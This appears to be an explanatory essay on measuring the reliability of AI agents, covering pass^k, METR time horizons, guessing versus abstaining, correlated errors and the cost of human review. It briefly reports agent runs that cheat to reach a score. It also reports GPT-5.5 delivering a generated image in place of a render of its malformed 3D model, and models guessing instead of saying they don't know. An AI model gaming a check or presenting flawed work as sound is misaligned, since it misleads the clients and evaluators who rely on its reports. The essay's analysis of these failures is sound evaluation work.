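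In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that measures how often an agent succeeds on every repeated attempt at the same task. GPT-4o resolved about 61% of the simulated retail requests on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts.

Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k values. Suppose two agents each complete 41% of freelance projects. One always succeeds on the same 41% and fails on the rest, so its pass^8 is also 41%. The other has a 41% chance of success on every project, so its pass^8 is less than 0.1%. A client could learn which projects to give the first agent, but could not rely on the second for any project.

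Developers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, more often than pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For a task that a model completes half the time, pass@4 is 94% and pass^4 is 6%. Pass@4 is relevant if someone can tell which of the four attempts is right, as a programmer can by running tests, while pass^4 is relevant if every attempt goes straight to a customer.

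Even an ordinary score may reflect a system's best performance. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's disclaimer for GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A customer who uses a cheaper setting may get a lower average than the published score.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that specifies the required success rate. Its "50% time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated this horizon at 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

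Few employers would accept a coin flip, and the length shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an analysis of earlier METR data in which the 80% horizon is roughly a quarter of the 50% one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would be a little under three hours. If the risk of failure is constant over time, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

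$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

where T is the 50% horizon. On this simple model the 80% horizon is closer to a third of T, and a 99% success rate would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to tasks of about ten minutes.

Real failures aren't always this regular. Margondai and colleagues also describe a 2025 simulation in which models ran a small vending business. Every model tested got stuck in a loop of errors in some runs, while other runs went well.

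The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on what counts as success. METR's estimate is 11.3 hours if it counts attempts to cheat as failures, more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if it discards them. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. A run that cheats to reach a high score may look successful, but it has failed for someone relying on the work.

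### Failures that nobody notices

A failure does much less harm when the user can see it. If the system with a mean of 7 produces obvious nonsense in its bad 5% of reports, the user can run it again. This takes an average of 1.05 attempts per report, and every report the user keeps scores 7.3, slightly higher than the person's reports. If the bad reports look just like the good ones, the user keeps them all.

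*DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which sells AI training data, describes a hidden failure. A client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so a long enough delay to the sale could have cost her the whole tax break. Everything she read was accurate, and she didn't know there was a deadline to ask about.

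In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it came from an image generator rather than the 3D model it was supposed to show, which was malformed. A rater who looked only at the image might have scored it highly.

### Guessing and abstaining

When a model doesn't know something, it can say so or it can guess. A wrong guess usually looks the same as a right answer. Tests that count only correct answers encourage guessing, because a wrong answer costs nothing and a lucky one earns a point. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing then pays only if the probability of being right is above

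$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess with a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. Its rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. (The Astra and Opus figures are for maximum effort, and Carbon's is for high effort.)

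These rates don't include the questions a model gets right, so they have to be combined with accuracy. Suppose system A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while system B answers 50 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 23.6 | 16.4 | 72% |
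| System B | 50 | 2 | 48 | 96% |

System A has the higher average score, but system B is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good. In medicine or law, the harm is often far greater than that. But with system B, somebody has to find the 48 missing answers elsewhere.

### One mistake, many users

Suppose 1,000 people ask about the same tax rule. If each asks a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 people will get bad advice, and the number will rarely be below 35 or above 65. If they all ask one model that has a 5% chance of being wrong about any given rule and always gives the same answer, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

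The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous when losses add up, as they would if a thousand firms made the same payroll mistake or a hundred hospitals used the same wrong dose. Ordinary safeguards such as second opinions also stop working, because a client who asks the same model again probably won't discover an error that another adviser might catch.

GDPval contains a mild example of a repeated fault. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. A new prompt instructing the model to convert its work to images and inspect them eliminated the black squares and cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors to 64%. The model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

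Shared faults are more widespread, but they are also easier to fix. A developer who finds one can correct it for every user at once, while a thousand advisers would each have to learn about their own mistake. People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. The web-design practitioners, for example, kept agreeing on the wrong page.

Using one AI system to check another doesn't solve the problem if both have the same weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about as many projects from four older agents as human evaluators did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center says the judge accepted too many projects because judging them requires opening the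 files in professional software and using it competently, which is also what the agents doing the work do worst. For example, a judge that can't operate the 3D program won't discover that the bathroom image is fake.

### The alternative is checked human work

Organizations rarely use a person's first draft as it stands. An editor reviews a reporter's article, and a senior lawyer reviews a junior lawyer's contract. A study that compares AI output with raw human drafts therefore leaves out part of the process that the AI would replace.

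If a share f of drafts contains a serious error and reviewers catch a share c of those errors, the share that gets through is

$$f(1-c)$$

Suppose 5% of human drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, so 1% of the finished work is faulty. An AI system whose drafts also fail 5% of the time matches the human drafts, but a firm that published the AI drafts unchecked would let through five times as many errors. Keeping the reviewers brings the rate back to 1% only if they catch the AI's errors as often as they catch people's. If the AI's errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 40%, 3% of the finished work is faulty.

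Checking also uses up most of the time that AI appears to save. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who has a model attempt a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the professional's own time and w the share of results that are good enough. On GDPval, review took an average of 109 minutes and the task itself 404. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professional before any checking. With review and a w of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the professional would have been better off without the model.

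If 85% of results were good enough, the professional would work 2.3 times as fast. With a model that never failed, the professional would still work only 3.6 times as fast if each review took 109 minutes. To save more time, the firm would have to check less, which it could do only if failures were rare and mild enough. The model would look worse if these estimates included the harm from catastrophic mistakes that reviewers miss, and better if they included the time firms already spend reviewing human work.

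### People fail too

The strictest standards of reliability can be unfair to AI, because people don't meet them either. When researchers built GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, specialists who had or nearly had PhDs scored 65% in their own fields. According to Margondai and colleagues, the specialists would have scored 74% without the mistakes they later recognized. Even the vendor's translation that beat Microsoft's system had errors in more than half of its sentences.

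The human success rate in the Remote Labor Index is 100% by construction. Each project comes with one human deliverable, which the researchers included because it successfully completed the work. The index leaves out projects that a freelancer abandoned or botched, and a second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't always have equalled the first. Fable 5.2's 41.3% should be compared with how often a newly hired freelancer would produce acceptable work, which the index doesn't measure.

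For some uses, average quality is the right thing to measure. Someone who asks for ten slogans and keeps one loses almost nothing if three are terrible. A bad birthday poem also does little harm, as does a bad first draft that an expert was going to rewrite. In these cases the user sees every failure, and a better average means less work.

Business use seems to follow average quality to some extent. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that use of its most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation across 19 departments as 0.34. Gains on the benchmark would account for only about 12% of the variation in growth, and with so few departments the correlation could easily be due to chance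 (p ≈ 0.15).
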